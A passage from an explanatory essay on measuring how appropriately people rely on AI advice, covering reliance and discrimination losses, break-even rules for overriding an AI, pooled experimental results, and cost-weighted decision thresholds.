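The person who always accepts the AI's advice loses all 20 available points. The person who chooses case by case overrides it as often as the rational decision-maker, but also loses 20 points because they override it in the wrong cases. An employer could help the first person by explaining that the AI can't read letters, so people should trust their own judgment more when a file contains one. The second person already overrides often enough but needs to learn which cases call for it.

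Both losses are percentages of the available gain, so they can exceed 100%. Someone who ignores the AI gets 700 right, which is 220 below the rational benchmark, so their reliance loss is 1,100%.

Guo and colleagues measure losses in points because a wrong reliance rate may do very little harm. If the person were right in 51 of the 100 disagreements with a letter, accepting the AI's answer in all of them would make the reliance rate 29 percentage points too high but lose only two right answers. The simple count has the same weakness, since it treats a mistake made at almost even odds the same as one made when the odds were heavily against the person.

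In the current version of their paper, Guo and colleagues leave the AI's explanation out of what the rational decision-maker sees because, they reason, it can only be a less complete version of what is already in the case and the recommendation. A better explanation therefore can't raise the rational benchmark, although it may help real people get closer to it. This fits Fok and Weld's maze example, where the path is already in the maze and the AI's drawing only makes it quicker to find.

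### Three experiments reconsidered

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to data from three published experiments. The most revealing is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people and AI systems of similar accuracy did better together than either did alone. Guo and colleagues analyzed the part in which people answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation. Others saw an explanation of its top choice, of its top two choices, or of one or two depending on the question.

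Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations failed to raise accuracy because they made people rely too much on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirm that people in all four groups accepted the AI's answers more often than the rational decision-maker would have. But the extra reliance did little harm, because the mis-reliant benchmark was very close to the rational benchmark in every group. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

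In this experiment, warning people to accept less of the AI's advice would have recovered only the small reliance loss, even if the warnings were perfectly judged. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognize the questions on which the AI is likely to fail. They also found that the teams did better than the AI alone but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

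In the next experiment, from Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan concluded that people performed better, and trusted the AI more, as the display showed them more information from the AI. Guo and colleagues found that the AI alone outscored the people it advised in every group they analyzed. It also outscored the mis-reliant benchmark, which means participants overrode the AI so often that they would have scored below it even if they had chosen the best cases to override. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance because there was so little to gain.

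Guo and colleagues also compared a group that saw a heatmap of influential words with a group that saw a statement of the AI's accuracy. The two groups had similar reliance losses, but the group that saw the accuracy statement had a smaller discrimination loss. They think the statement helped people recognize when the AI was the better judge. It is unclear how it did so, since the accuracy figure was the same for every review.

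In the last experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021), participants predicted whether the police would re-arrest a defendant. Some saw the AI's forecast along with the defendant's profile, and others made their own prediction before seeing the forecast. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped people rely on the AI about as often as they should, without helping them choose the right cases in which to rely on it.

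Guo and colleagues also report that participants did better when they gave a probability of re-arrest than when they answered yes or no. The scoring probably explains part of this difference. A prediction scores one point minus the square of its distance from the truth, so answering "50%" for every defendant scores 0.75 each time, while guessing yes or no at random averages 0.5.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information decisions contain in another task, on a scale from 0%, for knowing nothing about the case, to 100%, for using everything available. The AI's predictions reached about 65%, and people's own decisions about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only about 30%, so they left more than half of the advice's value unused.

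### Where these measures can mislead

A person can have the right reliance rate and still make bad choices. In the 1,000 cases, someone who accepts the AI's answer in 71% of disagreements, chosen at random, neither over-relies nor under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, and their reliance loss is zero. But they get about 841 cases right, 59 fewer than if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The two losses therefore have to be considered together.

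Discrimination loss can also have more than one cause. Guo and colleagues note that people may misjudge how likely the AI is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves. These errors call for different remedies, but the measure does not distinguish them.

The largest practical difficulty is estimating the rational benchmark. This is easy when cases fall into a few groups, as the letters do, because a researcher can count how often the person and the AI are right in each group. But every hotel review is different, and a researcher can't calculate odds from only one review of each kind.

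Guo and colleagues use two methods to get around this. The first treats the experiment's data as the whole truth, so each case is the only one of its kind. The rational decision-maker then effectively knows who is right in every case, which gives an upper limit. The second groups similar cases and estimates the odds within each group, using separate data to check that the groups don't just reflect chance patterns. This gives a lower limit, because the rational decision-maker has to ignore differences within a group.

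The choice of method can change the diagnosis. Suppose the researcher in the running example uses the upper limit. The rational decision-maker then picks the right side of every disagreement and gets 970 cases right. To do so, they accept the AI's answer in 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%. The person who chooses case by case accepts 71%, so by this method they under-rely on the AI. Of the 70 points they could have gained, they lose 30 by accepting too few answers and 40 by choosing the wrong cases, which gives a reliance loss of 43% and a discrimination loss of 57%. When the cases were grouped by whether the file contains a letter, the same person had a reliance loss of 0% and a discrimination loss of 100%.

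Someone who meets the per-decision standard in every disagreement would also score 970, the upper limit. A researcher who uses this limit is therefore again judging people by answers they could not have known, and some of the discrimination loss will come from cases that nobody could have told apart. Guo and colleagues used the upper limit for their main results on all three experiments, then repeated the analysis with grouped cases. They report that their conclusions held, including that discrimination loss was the main loss in the LSAT experiment. Their description of the repeated re-arrest analysis is harder to follow, since it appears to credit the smaller reliance loss to the group that saw the AI's forecast at once.

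The rational decision-maker can also choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues concede that this may not suit predictions such as prices, where people often settle on a figure between the two. If the person estimates $10,000, the AI estimates $14,000 and the true price is $12,000, averaging the two beats the "best possible" result. On a four-option exam question, a person who sees that both answers are wrong can also beat it by choosing a third, correct option.

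### Outcome or expectation, one decision or many

The dispute between the two standards mixes up two questions. One is whether to judge a decision by how it turned out or by what was likely when the person made it. The other is whether to judge one decision or a whole set. Either answer to the first can go with either answer to the second, so there are four kinds of measure.

| | Judged by how things turned out | Judged by what was likely at the time |
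|---|---|---|
| One decision | Fok and Weld's outcome-graded reliance; the labels for single decisions in the simple count, RAIR and RSR, and the dominance view | Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance |
| A whole set of decisions | Over-reliance and under-reliance rates; RAIR and RSR; the appropriate reliance ratio; Schoeffer and colleagues' quality score; team accuracy; complementary performance | Guo and colleagues' rational baseline, rational benchmark, appropriate reliance rate, mis-reliant benchmark, reliance loss and discrimination loss; the value of information |

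The value of information is how much a piece of information could reduce a person's expected losses if they used it as well as possible. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses this value to measure how much an AI's advice could help people, as opposed to how much it does help them. The value is never negative, because a rational person can always ignore the advice. But real people can do worse with advice than without it if they give it too much weight.

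The lower left cell contains two kinds of measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes between research that looks separately at how people respond to good and bad AI output and research that measures only whether the person and the AI together do better than the person alone. Researchers often use both kinds. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, and five reported accuracy in the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. On that second measure, accuracy is 79% both for the person who always accepts and for the one who chooses case by case, so it can't distinguish them either.

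The reliance rate alone belongs in none of the four cells, because one can calculate it without knowing what was right or what was likely. Guo and colleagues use it to judge reliance by comparing it with the rational decision-maker's rate.

Researchers who answer Fok and Weld by saying that they measure a skill are judging many decisions together instead of one at a time, while Fok and Weld judge decisions by their expected results instead of their actual outcomes. Someone can make either change without the other. For example, a bank could judge a single loan decision on the day the clerk makes it, by asking whether the AI's forecast was more likely to be right than the clerk's own, without waiting to see whether the borrower repays.

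Over many decisions, the difference between average outcomes and expectations shrinks, and Guo and colleagues calculate a person's expected score by averaging how their decisions turned out. The measures still differ in their standard of comparison. A perfect RAIR and RSR mean that the person chose the right side of every disagreement, while a reliance loss and discrimination loss of zero mean that they did as well as the information allowed. For a single decision, more data can't remove the difference between outcome and expectation, because the loan either defaults or it doesn't.

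Avery and Blake do perfectly on nearly every measure in the table. They accept the AI's answer exactly when it is correct, and each does as well as possible given their own answers and the AI's, so they have no reliance loss and no discrimination loss. Only team accuracy, 82% for Avery and 55% for Blake, shows that Avery is much better at the job.

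## When people cannot tell which advice is wrong

Avery and Blake accept the AI's answer only when it is correct, because its explanations show them which answers are correct. Few people who take advice from an AI can do this. A bank clerk or a car buyer may know that the AI is right more often than they are but be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. Their best rule is then to accept every answer, including the wrong ones.

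### Accepting a fixed share of the advice

In the 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900 and the person in 700, and they disagree in 340. Suppose the person has no idea which side of a disagreement is right. They accept the AI's answer in some share p of the disagreements and keep their own in the rest. They still get the 630 cases that both get right, plus a share p of the 270 that only the AI gets right and a share 1 − p of the 70 that only they get right:

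right answers = 630 + 270p + 70(1 − p) = 700 + 200p

The number of right answers rises in a straight line from 700, for someone who ignores the AI, to 900, for someone who always accepts its advice. Accepting another 10% of the disagreements always adds 20 right answers on average. A person who overrides the AI at random keeps some of the 70 answers that they had right and the AI had wrong, but loses almost four of the AI's right answers for each one kept.

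The AI is right in 270 of the 340 disagreements, or 79%. A person who cannot tell which advice is wrong would do worse by accepting its answer 79% of the time than by accepting it every time. Someone who knew the truth about every case would also accept 270 answers and override 70, but a person who picks the 70 blindly will on average override right advice 56 times and wrong advice 14 times. They get 859 cases right, 41 fewer than if they had accepted everything.

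Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general result for yes/no questions. They count the share of all advice that a person accepts, including advice the person already agreed with, and assume that the AI does better than a coin toss:

expected accuracy = (100% − AI accuracy) + (2 × AI accuracy − 100%) × share of advice accepted

When people cannot tell right advice from wrong, their accuracy rises as they accept more of the AI's advice and equals the AI's own accuracy when they accept all of it, so they can match the AI but never beat it. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its advice. Per 100 cases, they accept 49 right answers and 21 wrong ones, and override 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones, so they are correct 58% of the time.

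These people accept exactly as much advice as is correct, so by Schoeffer and colleagues' labels they neither over-rely nor under-rely. If they accepted all the advice, they would gain 12 points but count as over-relying. The problem does show up in Schoeffer and colleagues' proposed quality score, which is only 0.3 out of 1 for these people.

### Probability matching and accepting error

The same 58% comes up in an old laboratory task in which a person repeatedly guesses which of two lights will come on next. One light comes on 70% of the time, in random order, so someone who always guesses it is right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess it in about 70% of rounds and the other light in about 30%, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Psychologists call this probability matching. People tend to do it less when they play hundreds of rounds, see the result of each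 one and earn money for right guesses. People who use an AI at work often get little of this practice, feedback or reward.

People may vary their guesses partly because always guessing the more common light guarantees a wrong guess in 30% of rounds, while varying their guesses could, with enormous luck, get every round right. The per-decision standard is attractive for a similar reason. Its ideal is to make no errors, and a person who always accepts the AI's advice has given up on that ideal from the start.

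In a 1986 article, *Accepting Error to Make Less Error*, the psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued for giving up the attempt to get every case right. He was writing about an older dispute over whether clinicians should predict how patients will fare by judging each one individually or by using a statistical formula. Clinicians who use a formula have to accept in advance that it will be wrong about some patients, but those who try to explain every case usually make more errors. In the running example, the person who always accepts the AI's advice makes 100 errors, and the person who matches the AI's record makes 141.

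People seem to follow AI advice in rough proportion to how good they think it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, participants were more likely to switch to the AI's guess about a transcript the more accurate they expected the AI to be. They relied on it less after learning that it was less accurate than they had expected. Someone following the best rule would always switch if the AI was more accurate than they were, and otherwise never. But the gradual pattern doesn't prove that anyone was matching their reliance to the AI's expected accuracy. It would also appear if every participant followed an all-or-nothing rule but they differed in how accurate they believed themselves to be.

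### When overriding pays

Most people are not completely blind to the AI's errors, so it helps to know how well they must recognize them before overriding does any good. Let a be the AI's accuracy. On a yes/no question, each override of wrong advice adds a right answer and each override of right advice removes one:

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × (override rate on wrong advice) − a × (override rate on right advice)

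The team beats the AI only if the gain is larger than the loss, which gives the break-even rule:

override rate on wrong advice ÷ override rate on right advice > a ÷ (1 − a)

In other words, more than half of the person's overrides must be of wrong advice. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there is less wrong advice to find. The last column of the table assumes that a person catches half of the AI's errors.

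| AI accuracy | Ratio of override rates needed to break even | Most right advice the person can override without doing worse than the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 66.7% | 2 | 25% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The AI is right in 900 of the 1,000 cases, so overriding it improves the overall result only if the person overrides wrong answers at more than 9 times the rate of right ones. The person who chooses case by case overrides 50 of the 100 wrong answers (50%) and 50 of the 900 right ones (5.6%). The ratio is exactly 9, so this person ends up with the same 900 right answers as the person who always accepts.

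Someone who always gives their own answer overrides 70% of the AI's wrong advice and 30% of its right advice, a ratio of only 2.3. If they keep their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, the rates fall to 35% and 15%, but the ratio is still 2.3. Overriding less often at random reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain.

By the same rule, a person who is more accurate than the AI needs no special skill at spotting its errors if their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The ratio of their override rates is then their accuracy divided by their error rate, which is above a ÷ (1 − a) exactly when they are more accurate than the AI.

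On questions with more than two answers the rule gets stricter, because overriding wrong advice no longer guarantees a right answer.

### The range of possible results

If we don't know whether the answers a person overrode were right or wrong, we can only calculate the best and worst possible results. Suppose an AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person accepts 90% of its advice, overriding ten answers in every hundred. Accuracy rises to 76.7% if all ten were wrong and falls to 56.7% if all ten were right. The table gives this range for other acceptance rates, along with the average accuracy of someone who chooses at random which answers to override.

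| Share of advice accepted | Lowest accuracy | Choosing blindly | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 76.7% |
| 66.7% | 33.3% | 55.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 50% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 13.3% | 40% | 53.3% |

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* lists an accuracy range of 43.3% to 77.7% in the row for 90% adherence to AI advice. The lower figure can't be right, because overriding the advice ten times in a hundred can't add 23 wrong answers.

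The bottom row shows that a person who overrides the AI too often cannot beat it, even if they catch all its mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that to have any chance of beating the AI, a person must accept more than a certain share of its advice, equal to twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%. That share is one third for an AI that is right two thirds of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

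At 90% acceptance, the blind result is below the middle of the range, which is 66.7%, the AI's own accuracy. To reach the middle, half of a person's overrides would have to fall on wrong advice, although only a third of the advice is wrong. *An Empirical Evaluation* predicted before its experiment that people's accuracy would be close to the middle of the range. For anyone who accepts more than two thirds of the advice, this amounts to predicting that they will be about as accurate as the AI alone.

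The experiment was a pilot in which 121 people each made 12 loan decisions with advice from an AI that was right on eight of them. They first practiced on three applications, learned the correct decision for each, and saw the AI get one wrong. Anyone who therefore rejected a third of its advice, without being able to tell which advice was wrong, could expect to score 55.6%, compared with 66.7% for accepting all of it.

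Some participants also saw how much money the AI expected each choice to make or lose. They tended to accept its advice more often than the others did, especially when the advice was wrong. When the AI is usually right, accuracy improves if people accept right and wrong advice more often by the same amount. But accuracy can fall, even with a fairly good AI, if acceptance rises much more for wrong advice than for right advice. The results are preliminary, and the researchers had to estimate which decisions were correct.

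### Overrides in the used-car experiment

The used-car experiment is a good test of the break-even rule because Mishra and colleagues fixed the AI's accuracy at 75%. To do better than by following all of its advice, people therefore had to override wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they overrode right advice. The 240 participants were in four groups of 60, each with a different display.

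| What participants saw | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice overridden | Ratio | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 32% | 44% | 1.4 | 61.8% |
| Overall verdict and separate verdicts from photographs and technical details | 28% | 36% | 1.3 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 28% | 40% | 1.4 | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts, each with an explanation | 23% | 35% | 1.6 | 66.9% |

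No group got much more than halfway to the ratio of 3. Across the experiment, participants overrode the AI on 30.5 of every 100 listings. The AI was right on 20.8 of those and wrong on 9.7, so participants got about 11 fewer answers right per 100 than if they had accepted every verdict.

About 32% of their overrides fell on wrong advice. That was better than the 25% they would have got by choosing at random, but they needed more than 50%.

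The fuller displays led participants to accept more advice, both right and wrong. Overriding of wrong advice fell 0.88 points for each point that acceptance of right advice rose between the plainest display and the fullest. By the break-even rule, it could have fallen by up to 3 points for each point gained before accuracy declined.

The extra agreement came from listings where the separate verdicts matched. When the photographs and the technical details both pointed to "overpriced", for example, participants who could see this accepted right advice 80.0% of the time and overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% and 37.5% for those who couldn't. Accepting right advice more often added 6.9 correct answers per 100, and overriding wrong advice less often removed 3.1, so accuracy rose by 3.8 points even though people became much worse at catching errors.

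Matching verdicts were no reason to trust the AI more, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that it was right on 75% of them whether or not the verdicts matched. The verdicts also came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. When the verdicts conflicted, participants overrode about 46% of the wrong advice whether or not they were shown the conflict.

Participants showed little sign of differing in how well they judged when to override the advice. Their scores on 16 listings varied about as much as chance alone would produce. Those who said they knew more about car prices overrode more of the wrong advice, but they were not measurably more accurate overall, so they probably overrode more of the right advice too.

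### Opposite verdicts on the same data

In the used-car experiment, participants accepted 61% of the wrong advice (over-reliance) and overrode 28% of the right advice (under-reliance). A researcher applying the per-decision standard would compare these rates and conclude that participants trusted the AI too much. Under the policy standard, they trusted it too little, because they would have gained 11 points by accepting all of its advice. Nothing in their choices suggests that they knew which advice to reject.

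Over-reliance and accuracy also lead to opposite conclusions about the fuller displays. From the plainest display to the fullest, the over-reliance rate rose from 56% to 65%, while accuracy rose by five points. A designer who wanted to reduce over-reliance would reject the fullest display, even though it helped people most.

Some of the conflict comes from what the rates leave out. Wrong advice made up only a quarter of the listings, so 61% of it is 15.3 listings per 100, while 28% of the right advice is 20.8. Counting mistakes instead of comparing rates would therefore point to under-reliance. But counting mistakes doesn't always remove the conflict. Suppose that in the running example someone overrides 40 of the 900 right answers and 30 of the 100 wrong ones:

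- They get 890 cases right, 10 fewer than if they had accepted everything.
- Of their 110 mistakes, 70 come from accepting wrong advice and 40 from overriding right advice.

Most of this person's mistakes look like over-reliance, since 70 of them are AI errors they accepted. Yet they would do better if they never overrode the AI. They cannot remove the accepted errors without adding others. If they overrode twice as many answers and were just as good at picking out the wrong ones, they would lose 80 right answers, gain 60 and end up with 880 right.

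Guo and colleagues, who noticed such conflicts in published experiments, warn that a mistaken diagnosis leads researchers to try the wrong remedy. Cognitive forcing, for example, means designing the display so that people have to think before they accept an answer. It could help people who can work out the answer but aren't making the effort, but it does harm if it only makes people override more. In the used-car experiment, 100 extra overrides like those participants were already making would have corrected about 32 answers and spoiled about 68.

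A person who cannot tell right advice from wrong cannot resolve the conflict between the standards by changing how much advice they accept. If they accept 60% of all advice, they accept 60% of the wrong advice and override 40% of the right advice. Their over-reliance and under-reliance rates always add up to 100%, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount. Under the policy standard, the same person cannot over-rely on an AI that is right more than half the time, because accepting all its advice is the best they can do.

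### Results from 106 experiments

Pooled results can show whether overriding AI advice usually helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On the scale the same researchers used in 2026, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23.

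The average combines gains and losses. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat them both, by 0.46. The effect was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose between fixed options and +0.19 for tasks such as writing or making images, though that gain could be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the display, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

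According to the straight-line formula, someone who chooses blindly between their own answer and the AI's will score somewhere between the two. Participants scored 69% on the hotel reviews, which a person would get by accepting the AI's answer in 78% of disagreements, picked at random. Participants may have accepted it less often and had some ability to tell when it was right, but they could have got this score without that ability. On the birds, they scored 90%, and choosing blindly can't give more than 81%, so they must have recognized at least some of the cases in which the AI's answer was better than their own.

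The hotel reviews offered as much room for improvement as the birds. If the person's and the AI's mistakes were independent, perfect choices between their answers would have given 88% on the hotel reviews, 15 points above the AI, and 95% on the birds, 14 points above the people. So people plausibly chose much better between the two answers on birds. But part of the split in the pooled results has a simpler explanation. People who stick to their own answers lose little if those answers are better than the AI's, and a lot if they are worse.

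In their 2026 update for generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found a larger shortfall of 0.35 and a similar split. People gained a lot from the AI when it was better than they were, but not when they were better than the AI. They also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which fits the used-car results, where explanations led people to accept more advice. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these comparisons as exploratory, because experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others too.

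In both sets of studies, results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular clinic or bank. The averages also describe people who were not told to follow a rule, and few people choose to accept all the advice. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that, in the 2024 set, using the person alone or the AI alone would have been better on average than combining them, judging only by the kinds of performance the experimenters measured.

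### A person who adds nothing

A person who always accepts the AI's advice produces the same decisions as software that files the AI's answers automatically, and costs more. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) point out that most people expect a person and an AI together to do better than either alone, since otherwise one could use the better of the two. They acknowledge that law, ethics or safety may require a person to stay involved. But a person kept for safety who never overrides the AI doesn't make its decisions safer.

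This objection applies more to the job than to the clerk, who has chosen the best available rule by accepting everything. Telling the clerk to be more critical will not raise accuracy above the AI's. To do that, the employer has to give them a case file, training or tools that let them recognize some of the AI's errors.

A person who accepts all of the AI's advice is also only as accurate as the AI. In the running example, ignoring the AI becomes the better rule once the AI is right in fewer than 700 of the 1,000 cases, and a person who never compares its answers with their own may not notice that its accuracy has dropped. Raees and Papangelis associate this kind of compliance with automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine without looking further.

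Accepting all of the AI's advice is also no longer the best policy once a person can recognize a group of disagreements in which they are more likely than the AI to be right. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) includes a model of a worker who knows their own chance of being right on each case and uses the AI's answer whenever that chance falls below a cutoff. As the cutoff rises, the worker uses the AI more, and accuracy increases until the cutoff equals the AI's chance of being right, then falls. The graph of accuracy against AI use is therefore an upside-down U instead of a straight line.

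The letters in the earlier example have this effect. The person gets the most cases right, 920, by accepting the AI's answer only in cases without a letter, and drops back to 900 by accepting it in every case.

### Learning to recognize errors, and checking for them

Some evidence suggests that discrimination can be learned. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* became much better at picking the right answer when their two AI systems disagreed. The used-car experiment gave people no chance to learn this, because Mishra and colleagues never told participants whether a decision was correct. If discrimination were instead a fixed trait, employers could test for it and automate the jobs of people who lack it.

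Someone who always accepts the AI's advice doesn't find out what would have happened if they had tried to choose which advice to accept, unless they also record their own answers. In the running example, a person who overrides a random 10% of the disagreements to see what happens gets 880 cases right instead of 900. This can be worthwhile for a while if they learn the correct answers afterwards and the AI's errors follow some pattern. If the errors are random, or the answers never arrive, they get 20 fewer cases right and gain nothing from it. Writing down their own answer and then accepting the AI's doesn't reduce accuracy, and it still shows how often, and on what kinds of case, they would have been right.

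*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice plausible but false output from AI systems. It distinguishes three things that researchers often treat as one: being skeptical of an answer, checking it, and letting it affect the decision. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding anything wrong.

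General warnings mostly aim to make people more skeptical. In one of the experiments, medical students were about as likely to follow ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with the standard notice that it can make mistakes as without it. If the notice had made them more skeptical, the result might have been worse, because a warning that leads people to accept less advice, right or wrong, moves them down the straight line and away from the best result.

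Information about where an AI tends to fail is more promising. Cabrera and colleagues gave some participants such descriptions in the experiment with the hotel reviews and the birds, and Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. Like knowing that the AI can't read letters, a description identifies a group of cases that deserve a second look.

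People also don't need a general sense of where the AI fails if they can check the particular answer they are given. Blanchard and colleagues found that people are less likely to rely on an AI's wrong answers when it cites its sources or visibly contradicts itself. Explanations without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The explanations in the used-car experiment had no sources. Each described why GPT-5.1 had called a car reasonably priced or overpriced, but gave the buyer no new information about the car, such as what a similar one had sold for.

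Being able to check an answer in principle is not always enough. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and where to seek care. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

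## When some errors cost more than others, and checking costs time

A doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test wastes a healthy patient's afternoon, but one who sends a sick patient home may cause their death. In the 1,000 cases, every error counted the same, so the best rule was the one that led to the fewest errors. When some errors are worse than others, a person can sometimes do better by making more errors overall but fewer serious ones.

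### The cost threshold

Suppose a person must decide whether some condition is present, such as a disease in a patient or fraud in an insurance claim. A miss means treating the condition as absent when it is present, and a false alarm means treating it as present when it is absent. Let p be the chance that the condition is present, given everything the person knows. The two choices have these expected costs:

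acting as if the condition is absent: p × cost of a miss

acting as if the condition is present: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

The second choice is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 50%, and the best answer is the more likely one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The person should then sometimes act as if the condition is present even though it probably isn't.

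Suppose a missed disease costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. The AI's answer is "no disease", but the chance of disease is still 12%. Accepting the answer costs 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 on average, and overriding it costs 0.88 × 1 = 0.88, so overriding is better even though the AI is right 88% of the time. Over 1,000 such patients, a doctor who always accepts makes 120 errors at a total cost of 1,080, while one who always overrides makes 880 errors at a total cost of 880.

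Under the per-decision standard, 880 of those 1,000 overrides are under-reliance, but under the policy standard all 1,000 are appropriate and the doctor who accepts is over-relying. Fok and Weld's wording of the policy standard gives the wrong result here, because under it people should accept the AI's answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Their idea still works if we compare expected costs instead of chances of being right. Guo and colleagues' benchmarks need a similar change, from counting right answers to adding up the cost of wrong ones.

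The cost of accepting or overriding also depends on which answer the AI gives:

| AI's answer | Cost of accepting it when it is wrong | Cost of overriding it when it is right | Accept if it is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No disease" | 9 (a miss) | 1 (a false alarm) | 90% of the time |
| "Disease" | 1 (a false alarm) | 9 (a miss) | 10% of the time |

By the per-decision standard, over-reliance is the more serious error in the first row and under-reliance in the second. A single over-reliance rate for both kinds of answer does not show this difference.

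Suppose, as before, that the AI answers yes in 400 of the 1,000 cases, with 10 mistakes, and no in the other 600, with 90 mistakes. The table compares three people who accept every yes but treat the noes differently. The last person looks closely at the noes and overrides 200 of them. The AI was wrong on 70 of those and right on 130.

| Treatment of the AI's 600 noes | Right answers | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
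|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 900 | 90 | 10 | 820 |
| Override them all | 480 | 0 | 520 | 520 |
| Override 200 after a close look | 840 | 20 | 140 | 320 |

The most accurate person has the highest cost. If all errors cost the same, overriding the AI is worthwhile only when more than half of the overrides correct an error. In this example, when the AI's answer is "no", slightly more than one in ten is enough. The noes are wrong 15% of the time, so even someone who can't tell which are wrong does better by overriding all of them. But that means treating all 1,000 cases as a yes, which doesn't require an AI. At these costs, the AI is useful only to someone who can recognize some of its wrong noes.

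### Rare conditions

To use the threshold, a person needs a good estimate of p, and people often get it wrong by ignoring how common the condition is, an error psychologists call base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with breast cancer screening. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, and about 1% of the women screened have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer get a positive result, and so do 99 of the 990 without it. A woman with a positive result has only about a 7% chance of cancer.

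With a threshold of 10%, one positive result wouldn't justify acting as if she had cancer. It would justify that only if a miss were more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Doctors follow a positive mammogram with more tests, so a false alarm does much less harm than unnecessary treatment would.

An AI trained on data in which a rare condition appears often can overestimate how common that condition is. To study the effect on users, von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people in the UK to judge from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Participants had read that colds are extremely common and that dengue is very rare in Europe. They worked with two AI systems, one trained on equal numbers of each disease and one trained on data in which about 90% of patients had dengue. They judged 60 patients with each system, before and after seeing its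 advice. The researchers chose the cases so that each system was right half the time.

| | Trained on balanced data | Trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR: own wrong answers corrected by right advice | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR: own right answers kept against wrong advice | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the second system's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. But participants were also poor at judging when to follow its advice. They gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where the advice was wrong, and corrected a wrong answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right. The biased system's advice doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, compared with the balanced system's advice. As the experiment went on, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice on a case.

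The experiment is a poor test of whether people rely on an AI sensibly when a disease is rare. The researchers generated equal numbers of patients with each disease, so dengue was far more common among the cases than participants had reason to expect. A participant who rejected a correct diagnosis of dengue because the disease is rare in Europe lowered their RAIR, even though the rejection was reasonable. The researchers also didn't vary the consequences of errors, though they do point out that symptom checkers that raise too many alarms can cause distress and unnecessary visits to the doctor. Those harms would have to be weighed against the harm of missing a case of dengue.

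### Worthwhile advice that is usually wrong

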